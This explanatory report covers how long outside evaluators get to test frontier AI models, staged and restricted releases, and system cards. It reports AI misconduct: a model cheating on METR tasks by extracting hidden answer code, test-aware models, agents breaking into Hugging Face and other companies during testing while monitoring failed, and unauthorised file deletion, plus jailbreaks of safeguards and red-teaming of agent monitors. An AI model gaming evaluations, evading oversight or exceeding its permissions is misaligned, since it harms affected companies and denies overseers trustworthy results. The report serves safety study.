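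Testers may also work on a model for only part of the time they have access to it. SecureBio had access to GPT-5.5 for eight days, from 2 to 9 April 2026. Three of its scientists spent about 22 hours in total questioning the model by hand, roughly one working day each, alongside automated tests. For other models, only the hours are public. CMOtech UK reported that testers in an external bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours on Claude Fable 5 without finding a universal jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that works for many different requests. A thousand hours could be one tester working 40 hours a week for almost six months, or 100 testers working ten hours each.

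GPT-4's months of testing are an especially poor comparison for o1-preview's six days. Outside experts probed GPT-4 by hand while OpenAI was still training it, whereas METR's later testing periods were for measuring nearly finished models.

### Reports of hurried testing inside OpenAI

Most safety testing happens inside the labs, and the evidence about it comes mainly from staff talking to reporters. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into about a week to meet a launch date in May. OpenAI denied cutting corners but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful for its teams. Outside red-teamers had been testing versions of GPT-4o since early March, about two and a half months before launch. The length of testing can therefore vary widely between different kinds of tests on the same model.

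In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that the problem had spread beyond one launch. Eight people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that OpenAI had recently given staff and outside groups only days to evaluate its models, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025). They also said the tests had become less thorough, with less time and fewer resources for reducing risks. Semafor's *OpenAI slashes time given to safety testing as it races to innovate* (2025) relayed that OpenAI used to allow months. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*, whose headline quotes a current tester, reported that OpenAI spent six months testing GPT-4 but now sometimes allowed less than a week.

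OpenAI told the Financial Times that it had made its evaluations more efficient, partly by automating tests. When another reporter asked about the story, a spokesperson pointed to the company's newly updated Preparedness Framework.

Eight sources are good support for a claim about OpenAI's internal practice, and METR's week with GPT-4.5 that February fits what they described. How much testing time fell is less certain, because GPT-4's six months were not all spent on testing. Not every tester was limited to a few days. METR had spent at least 15 days on o3 when OpenAI launched it, five days after the story came out.

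By July 2026, testers at several organisations were complaining that they had far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks, according to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. They didn't name the models or the labs, and the article includes no lab's reply about testing time. But a month earlier, OpenAI wrote in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it had spent "multiple weeks" looking for weaknesses in the model's safeguards and fixing them. Both accounts could be true, because a lab can spend weeks on its own tests and still give outsiders only a few days.

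### When evaluators ran out of time

A short testing period matters most when it changes what an evaluator can conclude. METR had six days to test o1-preview. It found that the model did no better on its tests than the best public models, but could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's abilities. This was because small changes to the software around the model had raised its scores substantially, and many of its remaining failures looked fixable. With more time, METR could have fixed some of those failures and seen how much further the scores rose.

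Apollo Research had a similar problem with Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic gave it one version of the model on 24 January 2026 and a second version two days later. In preliminary tests, the model often wrote that it seemed to be in a test, so Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's real inclinations without new experiments. It expected those experiments to take significant time and decided not to give a formal assessment. Anthropic launched the model on 5 February, eight weekdays after the second version arrived, and Apollo has indicated that it had less time to test than these dates suggest.

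Apollo said it stopped for lack of time, and it had experiments in mind that it could have tried. It might have struggled with this model even with more time, since nobody has a reliable way to assess a model that recognises tests. Anthropic reported Apollo's decision to stop in its system card, so readers at least know the assessment is missing.

More days would have helped much less with GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the GPT-5.6 models. METR (2026) tried to estimate its time horizon, the length of task, measured by how long people need, that a model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task, for instance, it extracted hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated the cheating:

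| How METR counted cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these numbers a robust measurement. It judged that Sol could not fully automate AI research, but it based this judgment largely on other test scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend.

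The UK AI Security Institute had enough time to find problems in the same model. It found universal jailbreaks for cyberattacks in every round of testing, often within hours. OpenAI worked to fix the jailbreaks the institute reported, but the institute expected further testing to find more. More time would probably have uncovered more jailbreaks, but OpenAI would still have had to decide whether to launch with others undiscovered.

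### Is competition the cause?

If competition is shortening testing, testing periods should be shortest when a launch date is fixed and rivals are close, and evaluators should run out of time rather than finish early. Several cases fit this pattern. METR, Apollo and the Financial Times' sources all described unfinished or less thorough work. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic acknowledged that it had given outside evaluators "fairly short notice" and thanked them for a fast turnaround. The UK AI Security Institute had only three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, which came out on the same day as OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex.

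None of this evidence links a particular rival's launch to a particular cut in testing. GPT-5.2 would be a better test case, because OpenAI reportedly moved its launch forward under pressure from Gemini 3, but miclchen's collection includes no outside testing window for it. Competition also doesn't explain the longest windows. OpenAI and its rivals were competing hard in the summers of 2025 and 2026, when METR had three weeks with GPT-5 and private red teams had over a month with GPT-5.6.

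**Automated tests** can let a lab do the same amount of testing in fewer days. If automation fully explained the shorter testing periods, tests would cover as much as before and testers would have little to complain about. Automation has certainly saved time. METR could rerun its tests on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max within days only because software runs and scores most of them. OpenAI used over 700,000 GPU hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6, which would take 80 chips about a year but 10,000 chips about three days. The best jailbreak it found initially defeated the safeguards on 10% of a set of cyber tasks. After OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, it defeated them on none.

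But automated tests don't do everything that the human tests they replace did. For GPT-4.5, OpenAI reused attacks from recent red-teaming of other models instead of having people attack the new model directly. On one set of attacks, GPT-4.5 gave safe answers 51% of the time and o3-mini 26%. OpenAI noted that o3-mini's low score was expected because testers had built the set against that model. By the same logic, people attacking GPT-4.5 directly would probably have found weaknesses that the old attacks missed, so the 51% likely makes GPT-4.5 look safer than new human testing would have.

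**Smaller updates** need less testing, because evaluators can rely on what they learned from the previous model. If this explained the short windows, the most novel models would have the longest ones. GPT-5 fits this pattern, with a longer window than GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR judged a low-risk incremental improvement, with a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes against GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. GPT-4.5 also fits, since it had a seven-day window and OpenAI described it as "not a frontier model". The clear exception is o1-preview, OpenAI's first released reasoning model. AEF-1 recommends 20 business days for such novel systems, but METR had only six days.

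Frequent updates put pressure on testing even when no lab is rushing. If a lab released a model every month and allowed 20 business days to test each one, evaluators would be at work on 240 of the year's roughly 260 weekdays. An evaluator serving three such labs would need three full teams. Small improvements also compound, so twelve updates that each make a model 6% better would double its performance. Evaluators who compare each model only with the previous one could approve every update without ever examining the total change. METR reduces this risk by setting a limit in advance. It treated further development after GPT-5 as incremental only if the improvement was no larger than that from o3 to GPT-5.

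**Scarce computing power** would instead leave evaluators with enough days but unable to use them fully. Researchers told Axios that they often share a single connection to a model with other testers and quickly reach its usage limit. METR allowed GPT-5.1-Codex-Max up to 32 million tokens, or fragments of text, for each attempt at its 170 tasks, so one attempt at every task could use up to 5.4 billion tokens. If the lab capped use at a million tokens a minute, that would take almost four days. If three evaluators shared the cap equally, it would take more than eleven, so an eight-day window would be too short.

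Safety testing also has costs besides the labs' chips. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios that a harder cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws at $50,000 to $100,000 each.

Labs' priorities also partly explain why outside testers have little time and computing power. OpenAI used 700,000 GPU hours on its own search for jailbreaks in the same summer that outside testers were complaining about limits. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that testing windows are short and access is limited because labs let evaluators in voluntarily. A lab that needs neither an evaluator's approval nor its report can give the evaluator only whatever time and computing power is left over.

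**Continuous testing** would make the last few days before a launch less important. If labs were moving to it, they would spend less time testing just before release and do more tests during training and after launch. There are signs of this. OpenAI ran automated tests for dangerous abilities throughout GPT-4.5's training, and it is still testing GPT-5.6 after its launch. METR's own work has shifted the same way. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists six reports written with labs in 2025 but only two in 2026 up to September. METR also carried out two wider risk assessments in 2026, one in February and March and another from August to October.

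One evaluation can also cover later models. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR projected OpenAI's progress six months ahead and estimated that, in a bad case, a model might reach a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR judged that level too low to pose the dangers it was studying. If progress stays on trend, METR has less need to repeat the full evaluation for every release, though a sudden breakthrough would invalidate the projection.

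Marius Hobbhahn, Apollo's chief executive, argues that outside testing should move into the training period because a badly misaligned model could do harm before its release. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing. METR's wider exercises and Anthropic's promise of embedded evaluators date from 2026, so they can't explain why METR had only six days with o1-preview in 2024.

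Testing can also be dangerous, which may explain the most extreme case in the table. Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AI Security Institute before release, after an earlier Claude model had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic had paused some external cyber evaluations and tightened its controls after the incident, but does not explain why Anthropic treated this model differently. If safety was the reason, competition had little to do with the decision.

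Competition is the best explanation for short testing windows on new kinds of model and for evaluators stopping with work unfinished. If automation or smaller updates were the reason, evaluators should have had enough time. Smaller updates explain the short windows for GPT-4.5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max about as well as competition does, and continuous testing probably accounts for part of the change in 2026. The evidence is strong enough to say that outside evaluators usually have too little time, but not that the time has steadily fallen or that rivals are the main reason. Labs could make the causes much easier to separate by publishing both the window they first planned for each model and the one they gave.

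## Whether restricted and staged release buys time

A lab that wants more time before a full launch can release weaker versions first or give the finished model to a small group. The extra time helps only if somebody uses it, for instance to patch software, repair the model's safeguards or study how people misuse the model. The best-known delays had different purposes and lasted from two weeks to nine months.

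| Model | Period of limited access | Length | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 14 February to 5 November 2019 | 264 days | To study misuse before publishing the full model |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April to 9 June 2026, when the filtered Fable 5 came out | 63 days | To let defenders fix software first |
| Claude Fable 5 | 12 June to 1 July 2026 | 19 days | To close a hole in the model's safeguards |
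| GPT-5.6 | 26 June to 9 July 2026 | 13 days | To let the US government assess the model |

### GPT-2's nine months

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 but at first published only the smallest of its four versions, which had 124 million weights. It worried that people would use the largest version to write misleading news, impersonate others or automate spam. It published a version with 355 million weights in May, one with 774 million on 20 August and the largest, with 1.5 billion, on 5 November.

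OpenAI used the delay to train a detector that recognised about 95% of the full model's text, and to let four outside research groups study versions that the public couldn't yet download. Researchers at Cornell University asked people to rate the credibility of articles the models had written. The full model scored 6.91 out of 10 and the version half its size scored 6.72, so OpenAI decided that publishing the full model would add little danger. That comparison took time, but OpenAI could have made it without publishing the smaller version first.

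OpenAI could find out whether people would misuse the smaller versions of GPT-2 only by releasing them. It said in its final report that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". The delay may have prevented misuse, or GPT-2 may never have been dangerous enough to need one. The second explanation seems more likely, since people can now download far stronger models.

Other groups soon replicated GPT-2. In August, OpenAI said it had spoken with more than five that had done so. None had published a full-size model, which OpenAI took as a sign that labs could coordinate, though with difficulty. Two days later, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, computer science graduates of Brown University, published their own full-size copy, with 1.5 billion weights. They had trained it with about $50,000 of cloud computing.

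The delay therefore gained at most the six months between the announcement and the copy's release. OpenAI withheld its full model for almost eleven more weeks, although anyone could already download a similar one. Few people could copy a frontier model for $50,000 today, but a lab's closest rivals have far more money.

### Nine weeks with Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos Preview, an unreleased model, had found serious flaws in widely used software. It gave the model only to selected partners, through a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could find and repair flaws before attackers had a similar tool. The UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete a simulated network intrusion from start to finish.

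Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, provides the clearest evidence that defenders used the time. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mozilla used Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 flaws in Firefox before the model's public release, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Claude Opus 4.6. Those repairs would have been much harder using the models already on sale.

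Firefox is a favourable case, though. Mozilla has its own security engineers, and the browser can update itself. A hospital that runs old software on hundreds of machines would take longer to fix a flaw. Landolt and colleagues cite an average of about 63 days for software companies to fix a known flaw. Defenders had about the same time before Anthropic released Fable 5, a filtered model of the same line, to the public. An organisation working at the average speed could have fixed a flaw before that release if it found the flaw on the first day, but not if it found it in May.

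Altman's complaint about "fear-based marketing" resembled what critics had said of OpenAI when it held back GPT-2. He had some basis for it, because Anthropic published summaries of the model's test scores with its warning, as Ding points out. Defenders needed those scores much less than the reports of unpatched flaws, which Anthropic sent privately to the people who could fix them. But the delay also led to hundreds of repairs, so it wasn't only marketing.

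Shortly after Anthropic's notice, OpenAI expanded its programme for giving trusted users access to its cybersecurity tools. The programme had been running since February, so only the expansion could have been a response to Mythos. Public records don't show that the notice changed OpenAI's model release schedule. If OpenAI was responding to Anthropic, part of its response was to equip more defenders, which Anthropic had said it wanted.

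It is also unclear how long defenders' head start lasted. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76* reports that by early July, the Chinese cybersecurity company 360 had announced a tool that it said matched Mythos. If the company was right, the head start lasted less than three months. The UK AI Security Institute estimates that downloadable models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, which would mean a somewhat longer head start.

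### How long defenders need

*The Oracle's Gambit*, from July 2026, tries to calculate the best head start to give defenders. An attacker has to find a flaw and write an exploit, a program that takes advantage of it, while a defender has to find the same flaw, write, test and ship a patch, and then wait for users to install it. A better AI model speeds up most of these steps but doesn't make users install updates sooner, so attackers gain more when both sides get the model at the same time.

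Landolt and colleagues represent this as a game in which the lab first chooses how many weeks defenders will have the new model before everyone else does. It can choose zero, which is an ordinary public release, or withhold the model from both the attacker and the defender for all 48 weeks of the game. The attacker and the defender then each attempt one step a week. The chance p that an attempt succeeds depends on which model that side has, and a step takes 1/p weeks on average.

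With Mythos Preview, for example, an attacker has a 31% chance each week of finding a flaw and then a 26% chance each week of turning it into an exploit. The two steps together take an average of 1/0.31 + 1/0.26, or about 7.1 weeks. The table applies the same calculation to both sides for a single flaw. Anyone without Mythos Preview uses Opus 4.6.

| Who has Mythos Preview | Attacker has an exploit after | Defender ships a patch after |
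|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 11.7 weeks | 13.2 weeks |
| Both sides | 7.1 weeks | 10.2 weeks |
| Defenders only | 11.7 weeks | 10.2 weeks |

Giving the model to both attackers and defenders doubles the attackers' lead, from about a week and a half to three weeks. If only defenders get it, the patch comes out a week and a half before the exploit. Even then, the patch helps only gradually, because users have to install it.

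The full game is harder to solve than these averages suggest. An attacker can study a new patch to work out which flaw it repairs, and both sides may have to choose between several flaws. Landolt and colleagues therefore start with the last week, when there is no future to consider, and work out each side's best choice in every possible situation. They use those results to find the best choices in the week before, and continue back to the start. After doing this for every length of head start, they pick the one that gives the lab the highest payoff:

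lab's payoff = defenders' welfare − (weekly cost of delay × weeks of delay)

In Landolt and colleagues' model, defenders' losses consist mostly of damage from attacks. One unit of damage is what an exploit does in a week when nobody has installed a patch, and each week of delay counts as a loss of 0.05 units. With two flaws, the best head start for Mythos Preview is 24 weeks, which cuts defenders' losses by about a quarter and the frequency of attacks by about a fifth compared with an immediate public release. With only one flaw, the best head start is about 12 weeks.

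Better models don't help defenders much if attackers get them too. When both sides move from GPT-4o to Mythos Preview, the frequency of attacks rises from 0.27 to 0.34 and defenders' losses fall only slightly, from 13.8 units to 13.2. The results depend most on the speed of writing and testing patches. AI tools that test patches faster might therefore help defenders as much as a longer head start would.

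The weekly success rates are the weakest part of the calculation. Nobody has measured them, so Landolt and colleagues had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 play a panel of five experts, including a malware specialist and a compliance officer, and estimate the rates from benchmark results and system cards. They then drew 150 sets of rates for each of four upgrades from one model to a stronger one, with a wider spread where the simulated experts disagreed more. Giving defenders early access was the lab's best choice in 80% of draws for the upgrade from Opus 4.5 to Opus 4.6, and in 95% for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview.

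Those percentages measure how well the result holds up under disagreement within the panel, not the chance that early access is the best policy in the real world. One model played all five roles, so they probably share many of its mistakes, and the rest of the game stays fixed across the draws.

The game also assumes that the lab cares about defenders' losses as much as the defenders do. This matters a good deal, because a lab that cared only about its own cost of delay would release the model at once. Landolt and colleagues had no public data on that cost, so they picked a value from the range in which the best head start is neither zero nor the maximum. They accept that their method identifies a strategy, not a precise duration.

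The game may also overstate how fast patches spread. In the game, users install a patch at a steady rate until everyone has it after nine weeks, a figure based on the 63-day average. At that rate, the average user would install the patch after only four and a half weeks. For the average to be 63 days, the last users would have to install it after about 18 weeks.

The game also has no rival labs, so attackers have to wait until the lab releases its model, but real attackers could use a similar model from somebody else. A 24-week head start would probably last longer than any American lab's lead. The most reliable finding is that defenders should get a dangerous model before attackers do. It follows more from the lengths of the two paths than from the invented numbers.

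### Delays that the government ordered

Anthropic tried to extend the defenders' advantage past June by putting filters on Fable 5, to give the public the model without its full hacking ability. Amazon reportedly discovered a jailbreak that got past the filters and let the model search for software flaws. On 12 June, three days after the launch, the US government barred non-US citizens from using Fable 5 or the unfiltered Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which users were US citizens, so it suspended access for everyone.

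On 30 June, Anthropic said it had worked with the government on a system that detected and blocked jailbreak attempts with high accuracy. It restored the model the next day. The 19-day delay therefore led to a specific repair, which many delays do not. It is less clear that the public needed protection in the meantime. Anthropic called the jailbreak narrow and said it gave attackers no more help than other public models already did. Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so, but blocking one model achieves little if attackers can switch to an equally useful one.

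The order also affected Mythos 5, which trusted organisations were using. Defenders therefore lost access as well as the public, which amounts to the embargo in *The Oracle's Gambit*, where neither attackers nor defenders have the new model and attackers still finish first. The government could have avoided this by restricting only Fable 5, since the jailbreak concerned Fable 5's filters and only vetted users had Mythos 5.

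At the government's request, OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners, then released it generally 13 days later. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #77* reports OpenAI's claim that by the general release it had dealt with the jailbreaks the UK AI Security Institute had found. Outside red teams had been attacking the safeguards for more than three weeks before the limited release, so OpenAI might have made some of these fixes even if the government had not made its request.

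After the general release, several users reported that the model had deleted files without permission. An OpenAI employee said such incidents were very rare and came from unsafe configurations. A small preview can miss a rare fault. If one session in 10,000 goes wrong and the partners run 2,000 sessions, they have only about an 18% chance of seeing the fault. A million public sessions would produce about a hundred cases. Restricted release is therefore better at giving experts time to look for a known danger than at revealing an unexpected one.

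Neither company seems to have lost its position by waiting two or three weeks. When GPT-5.6 came out, Fable 5 still scored slightly higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult test of academic knowledge (46.8% to 45.5%). SpaceXAI and Meta launched models that same week, but these performed about as well as versions of Claude and GPT from earlier in the year, so the delays didn't give a less careful lab the lead. But the government held back both leading companies within a month, so the episode is a poor test of what happens when one lab waits alone.

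### What a withheld model does inside the lab

A restricted release makes customers wait, but the lab's own staff can keep using the model, which is the most serious problem with the idea that it buys time. The delay makes it easier to patch software if attackers have to wait too, but it doesn't make it easier to learn to control more powerful models if the lab is using the withheld model to build them.

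In *If it's not safe for the public* (November 2026), the forum writer Jacob Brinton estimated how far Anthropic's internal models were ahead of its public ones. He used a chart from METR's assessment of research at Anthropic. The chart dates each internal model from when most employees could use it. He compared the best internal and public models on every day from late February to late September and found an average gap of about 5 points, or 5.4 if he counted Fable 5 as unavailable during its suspension.

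The points are on the AECI scale, which Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes as Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. On the original index, Epoch AI found that downloadable models trailed the frontier by an average of 8 points, or four months. If a point means about the same on both scales, which is uncertain, 5 points would be roughly two and a half months of progress. The chart also shows only what Anthropic let METR publish.

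Brinton's dates are easier to interpret than the points. Most of Anthropic's employees had an early version of Mythos by late February, about six weeks before the company warned the public. Defenders outside Anthropic had at most nine weeks with Mythos Preview before Fable 5 came out, while most of the company's employees had about fifteen weeks with the early version.

During those weeks, research at Anthropic was probably moving faster than before. METR's staff spent eleven weeks there from August to October, interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica,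 2026) reports that the estimated speedup falls to 1.4 times if models from other developers are included.

If research moved twice as fast as before, nine weeks set aside for patching would also bring as much progress as eighteen weeks used to. The delay wouldn't cause all of that progress, because Anthropic would presumably have used Mythos in its own research after a general release too. But withholding the model prevents anyone else from using it, so the lab gains on its rivals and outside researchers can't study the system doing the lab's research.

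Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, described that advantage openly in September, when he wrote that GPT-6 Astra was "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) recounts his claim that the model had raised productivity so much that his team brought some plans forward by six months. Sottiaux was promoting a new product, and the plans were for products rather than more capable models. But he had little reason to tell competitors that keeping Astra back had been an advantage unless he believed it.

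The calculation in *The Oracle's Gambit* treats each week of delay as a cost to the lab, but if exclusive use is valuable enough, waiting could cost the lab nothing or even benefit it. The lab would then have no commercial reason to end the head start once defenders had finished, and outsiders would find it hard to tell whether it was delaying for safety or for advantage.

### Harm before release

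A dangerous model can also do damage while the lab is keeping it from the public. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) compares AI testing with crash tests for cars. Testing before sale works well when the main danger is to the customer, but an AI model can be stolen or misbehave before it has any customers. After the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, Hobbhahn wrote that "external deployment is just no longer the important barrier for harm", as Axios reported.

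Keeping models from customers did not protect the companies those models broke into during testing. OpenAI had intentionally left its safeguards off for the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, reports that Anthropic's models broke into three companies during separate tests, running without the monitoring that the public versions had.

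Labs sometimes have to switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do, so the incidents don't prove that staff use unprotected models for everyday work. Alan Chan, a researcher at GovAI, told reporters that models inside labs often hadn't been through much safety testing and that "internal safeguards have not been deployed". If that is common, a restricted release can leave a model running in its least protected form. Preparing a model for public release at least forces the lab to finish some of its safeguards.

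The gap between internal and public models may grow. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, argues that as research speeds up, each month of delay means a larger difference in ability. He also expects releases to become less attractive to labs, because building filters, satisfying lawyers and risking a public backlash all slow research, and a lab may expect to earn much more by reaching superintelligence first than by selling its current model. Parekh (2026), in *The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer think their most capable internal models are safe to release, and that they were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only or whether to train them at all.

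Patel thinks a model too dangerous for the public is also too dangerous to help build its successor. He reasons that monitoring too weak to catch a customer making a biological weapon would also miss a model sabotaging the lab's research. His argument is convincing about monitoring but less so about jailbreaks. A lab's researchers aren't trying to trick the model into designing a weapon, so a weakness that rules out public release may do little harm inside the company. If the model itself might deceive people or break out of its limits, keeping it inside offers much less protection, because the lab would still give it access to computing power and the next model's training.

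## What system cards and outside evaluators can check

The public learns why a lab rushed or held back a model mostly from the lab. A system card lets readers check some of that reasoning, and outside evaluators can check more because labs show them unpublished material. Neither system cards nor evaluators can stop a launch, but they can make a careless one easier to spot, and some evaluators' findings have led labs to fix their safeguards.

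### From test result to launch decision

Suppose a lab reports in a system card that its model completed 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and concludes that the model is safe to release. Readers can't judge that conclusion unless they know what score would have changed the decision, how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance, and how well the safeguards on the released version work. *How Frontier AI Labs Present Safety Claims* (Samadi, 2026) examines eight release documents from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta to see whether an outsider could follow the steps from test result to safety claim to launch.

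In its system card for Claude 4, Anthropic explained which results would show that a model had crossed its threshold for help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, which would rule that out, and what it would do if the results fell in between. Claude Opus 4's results fell in between, so Anthropic released it with the stronger safeguards. Readers can see that Anthropic followed its own rule, even if they think the threshold is in the wrong place.

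In its report on Muse Spark, Meta judged that the model probably posed a high chemical and biological risk without safeguards, and an acceptable risk with them. The case for release therefore depended on the safeguards, so readers need to know how hard anyone had tried to break them.

OpenAI gave GPT-4o an overall risk rating of "medium" because the model scored medium on persuasion and lower in the other categories. Samadi points out that readers may remember the rating but forget the tests and thresholds behind it. For o1, OpenAI warned that its results were a lower bound on the risk, since better prompting or further training might bring out more ability. It also warned that the released model could perform differently from the near-final version it had tested.

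This comparison is one person's reading of eight documents, so it is more useful as a guide to what to look for than as a ranking of labs. Even with the clearest card, readers can check only whether the lab's conclusion follows from the results it reports. Checking the results themselves requires repeating the tests or seeing the lab's records.

Labs normally publish the system card with the model, so outsiders cannot use it to object to a hurried launch beforehand. The card can discourage haste only if the lab expects readers to notice what is missing.

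### Late and missing cards

In 2025, three leading labs released models without a card.

| Model | Released | Card published | What the company said |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 25 March 2025 | 16 April, 22 days later | Google called the release experimental |
| GPT-4.1 | 14 April 2025 | None | OpenAI said it was not a frontier model |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August, 42 days later | An adviser to xAI said the company had tested for dangerous abilities |

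Google's explanation was weak, because the public was already using the model, and people can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one. OpenAI's was more reasonable, since a model that adds little to what is already available needs less testing. But OpenAI decided for itself that GPT-4.1 added little, and without a system card, outsiders had little evidence for checking that claim. The xAI adviser didn't explain why the company hadn't published the results.

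A system card published after a model's release shows that the lab prioritized the launch over the documentation, but not that it skipped the tests. The lab may have finished them before launch without writing them up.

By late 2026, system cards had become normal at every major lab. Free Systems' *Model Cards*, an index for comparing labs' safety evidence, covers 28 cards from nine companies, including xAI's Grok 4.6 and two Chinese models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. Inclusion in the index shows that a model has a card, but not that the card was ready on launch day. California's SB 53 now makes a late risk summary a legal problem for the largest developers, as well as an embarrassment.

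The length of a system card is a poor guide to its quality. Anthropic's card for Claude 4 has 124 pages, while Google's for Gemini 3 Pro is short. But Google put most of its safety argument in a separate report under its Frontier Safety Framework and explained its test methods in a supplement, so anyone who counted only the card's pages would underestimate what Google disclosed. However, people pass around the short card and may never see the other documents.

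Important details can also be hard to find in a long system card. Free Systems puts GPT-6 Astra's card at about 28,000 words, which would take almost two hours to read at 250 words a minute. Samadi warns that so much detail can make readers confident before they understand the limits of the tests. A single page listing each danger threshold, the model's result and the decision that followed would help readers more than additional pages of benchmark scores.

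### What evaluators can see

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center, then METR's parent organisation, tested whether GPT-4 could acquire resources and copy itself. The Center had early versions of the model but not the final one, and it couldn't fine-tune the model (train it further for a particular task). OpenAI acknowledged both limits in its system card.

Fine-tuning matters because a model that fails a dangerous task may be unable to do it, or its developer may have trained it to refuse. Someone who stole the weights could train the refusals away. An evaluator who can only send the model questions may therefore mistake a trained refusal for a lack of ability.

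Labs have since shown evaluators much more, though they have kept control over what the public sees.

| Exercise | What evaluators had | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 tests, 2022 | Early versions of the model | No final model and no fine-tuning |
| METR's first review of an Anthropic risk report, 2025 | Redacted and unredacted drafts, and other material | Anthropic chose what to share |
| METR's study of four labs, February to March 2026 | Internal models, including their raw reasoning | Each lab approved which of its private evidence METR published |
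| METR at Anthropic, August to October 2026 | Training data on computing power, internal test scores, forecasts and interviews | Anthropic could redact anything that wasn't public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November 2026 | Selected models, training records, monitoring systems and staff | OpenAI can ask for redactions, and must confirm what staff say |

In every case the lab decided who got access. Chan, the former METR researcher, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged in its report on Anthropic that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

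Evaluators can sometimes improve safety without publishing anything that would help a rival. A METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents and found several new weaknesses, according to METR's *Updates*. OpenAI has said it patched the ones that affected its live systems, though METR hasn't verified this. METR had done a similar exercise at Anthropic in March. Such work is especially useful for models that a lab keeps to itself, because customers can't use them and find their faults.

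### Reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

Anthropic has the most detailed published rules for outside review. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires at least one full external review when a risk report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version omits too much for readers to judge the risk themselves. Anthropic told investors in November 2026 that it had reached the threshold for such models. METR's earlier reviews were voluntary, but if Anthropic stands by that statement, its next risk report, due by February 2027, will need an outside review unless the redactions are light.

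Anthropic chooses the reviewers, but its Long-Term Benefit Trust must approve them. A reviewing organisation may not have a financial interest in Anthropic, and individual reviewers may not be related to, in a relationship with or living with anyone who works there. Reviewers receive the report with only legally required redactions. They may publish anything that isn't confidential, including complaints about how Anthropic treated them. Anthropic also asks them to comment on whether its redactions to the public version were reasonable.

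Anthropic must send reviewers the report within a week of giving it to its board and the Trust, and it asks the reviewers to comment publicly within 30 days. The board may therefore see a report more than a month before the review is finished. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board receives the report and may later require this.

So far METR's reviews have come out long after the models went into use.

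| What METR reviewed | Models | Review published | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report on the risk of sabotage | Claude Opus 4.6, released 5 February 2026 | 12 March | 35 days |
| Automated research, February report | Claude Opus 4.6, released 5 February 2026 | 8 May | 92 days |
| Misalignment, August report | Models as of 15 July 2026 | 20 October | 97 days |
| Automated research, August report | Models as of 15 July 2026 | 5 November | 113 days |

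None of these reviews could have held back the release of the models they covered. By the time the last one appeared, Anthropic had released Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5.

In its May review, however, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low. Anthropic had relied partly on a staff survey with a small sample and coarse questions, and had counted a missing answer as a negative one. In a survey of ten people, one such mistake would shift the result by ten percentage points.

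METR still agreed that the risk was very low, based on evidence from after the launch, including its own tests and the absence of any public report that the model had automated a key field of research. So Anthropic had been right about Opus 4.6, but METR thought Anthropic's report didn't include enough evidence to show it. With a more dangerous model, a lab couldn't safely wait until after launch to gather the missing evidence.

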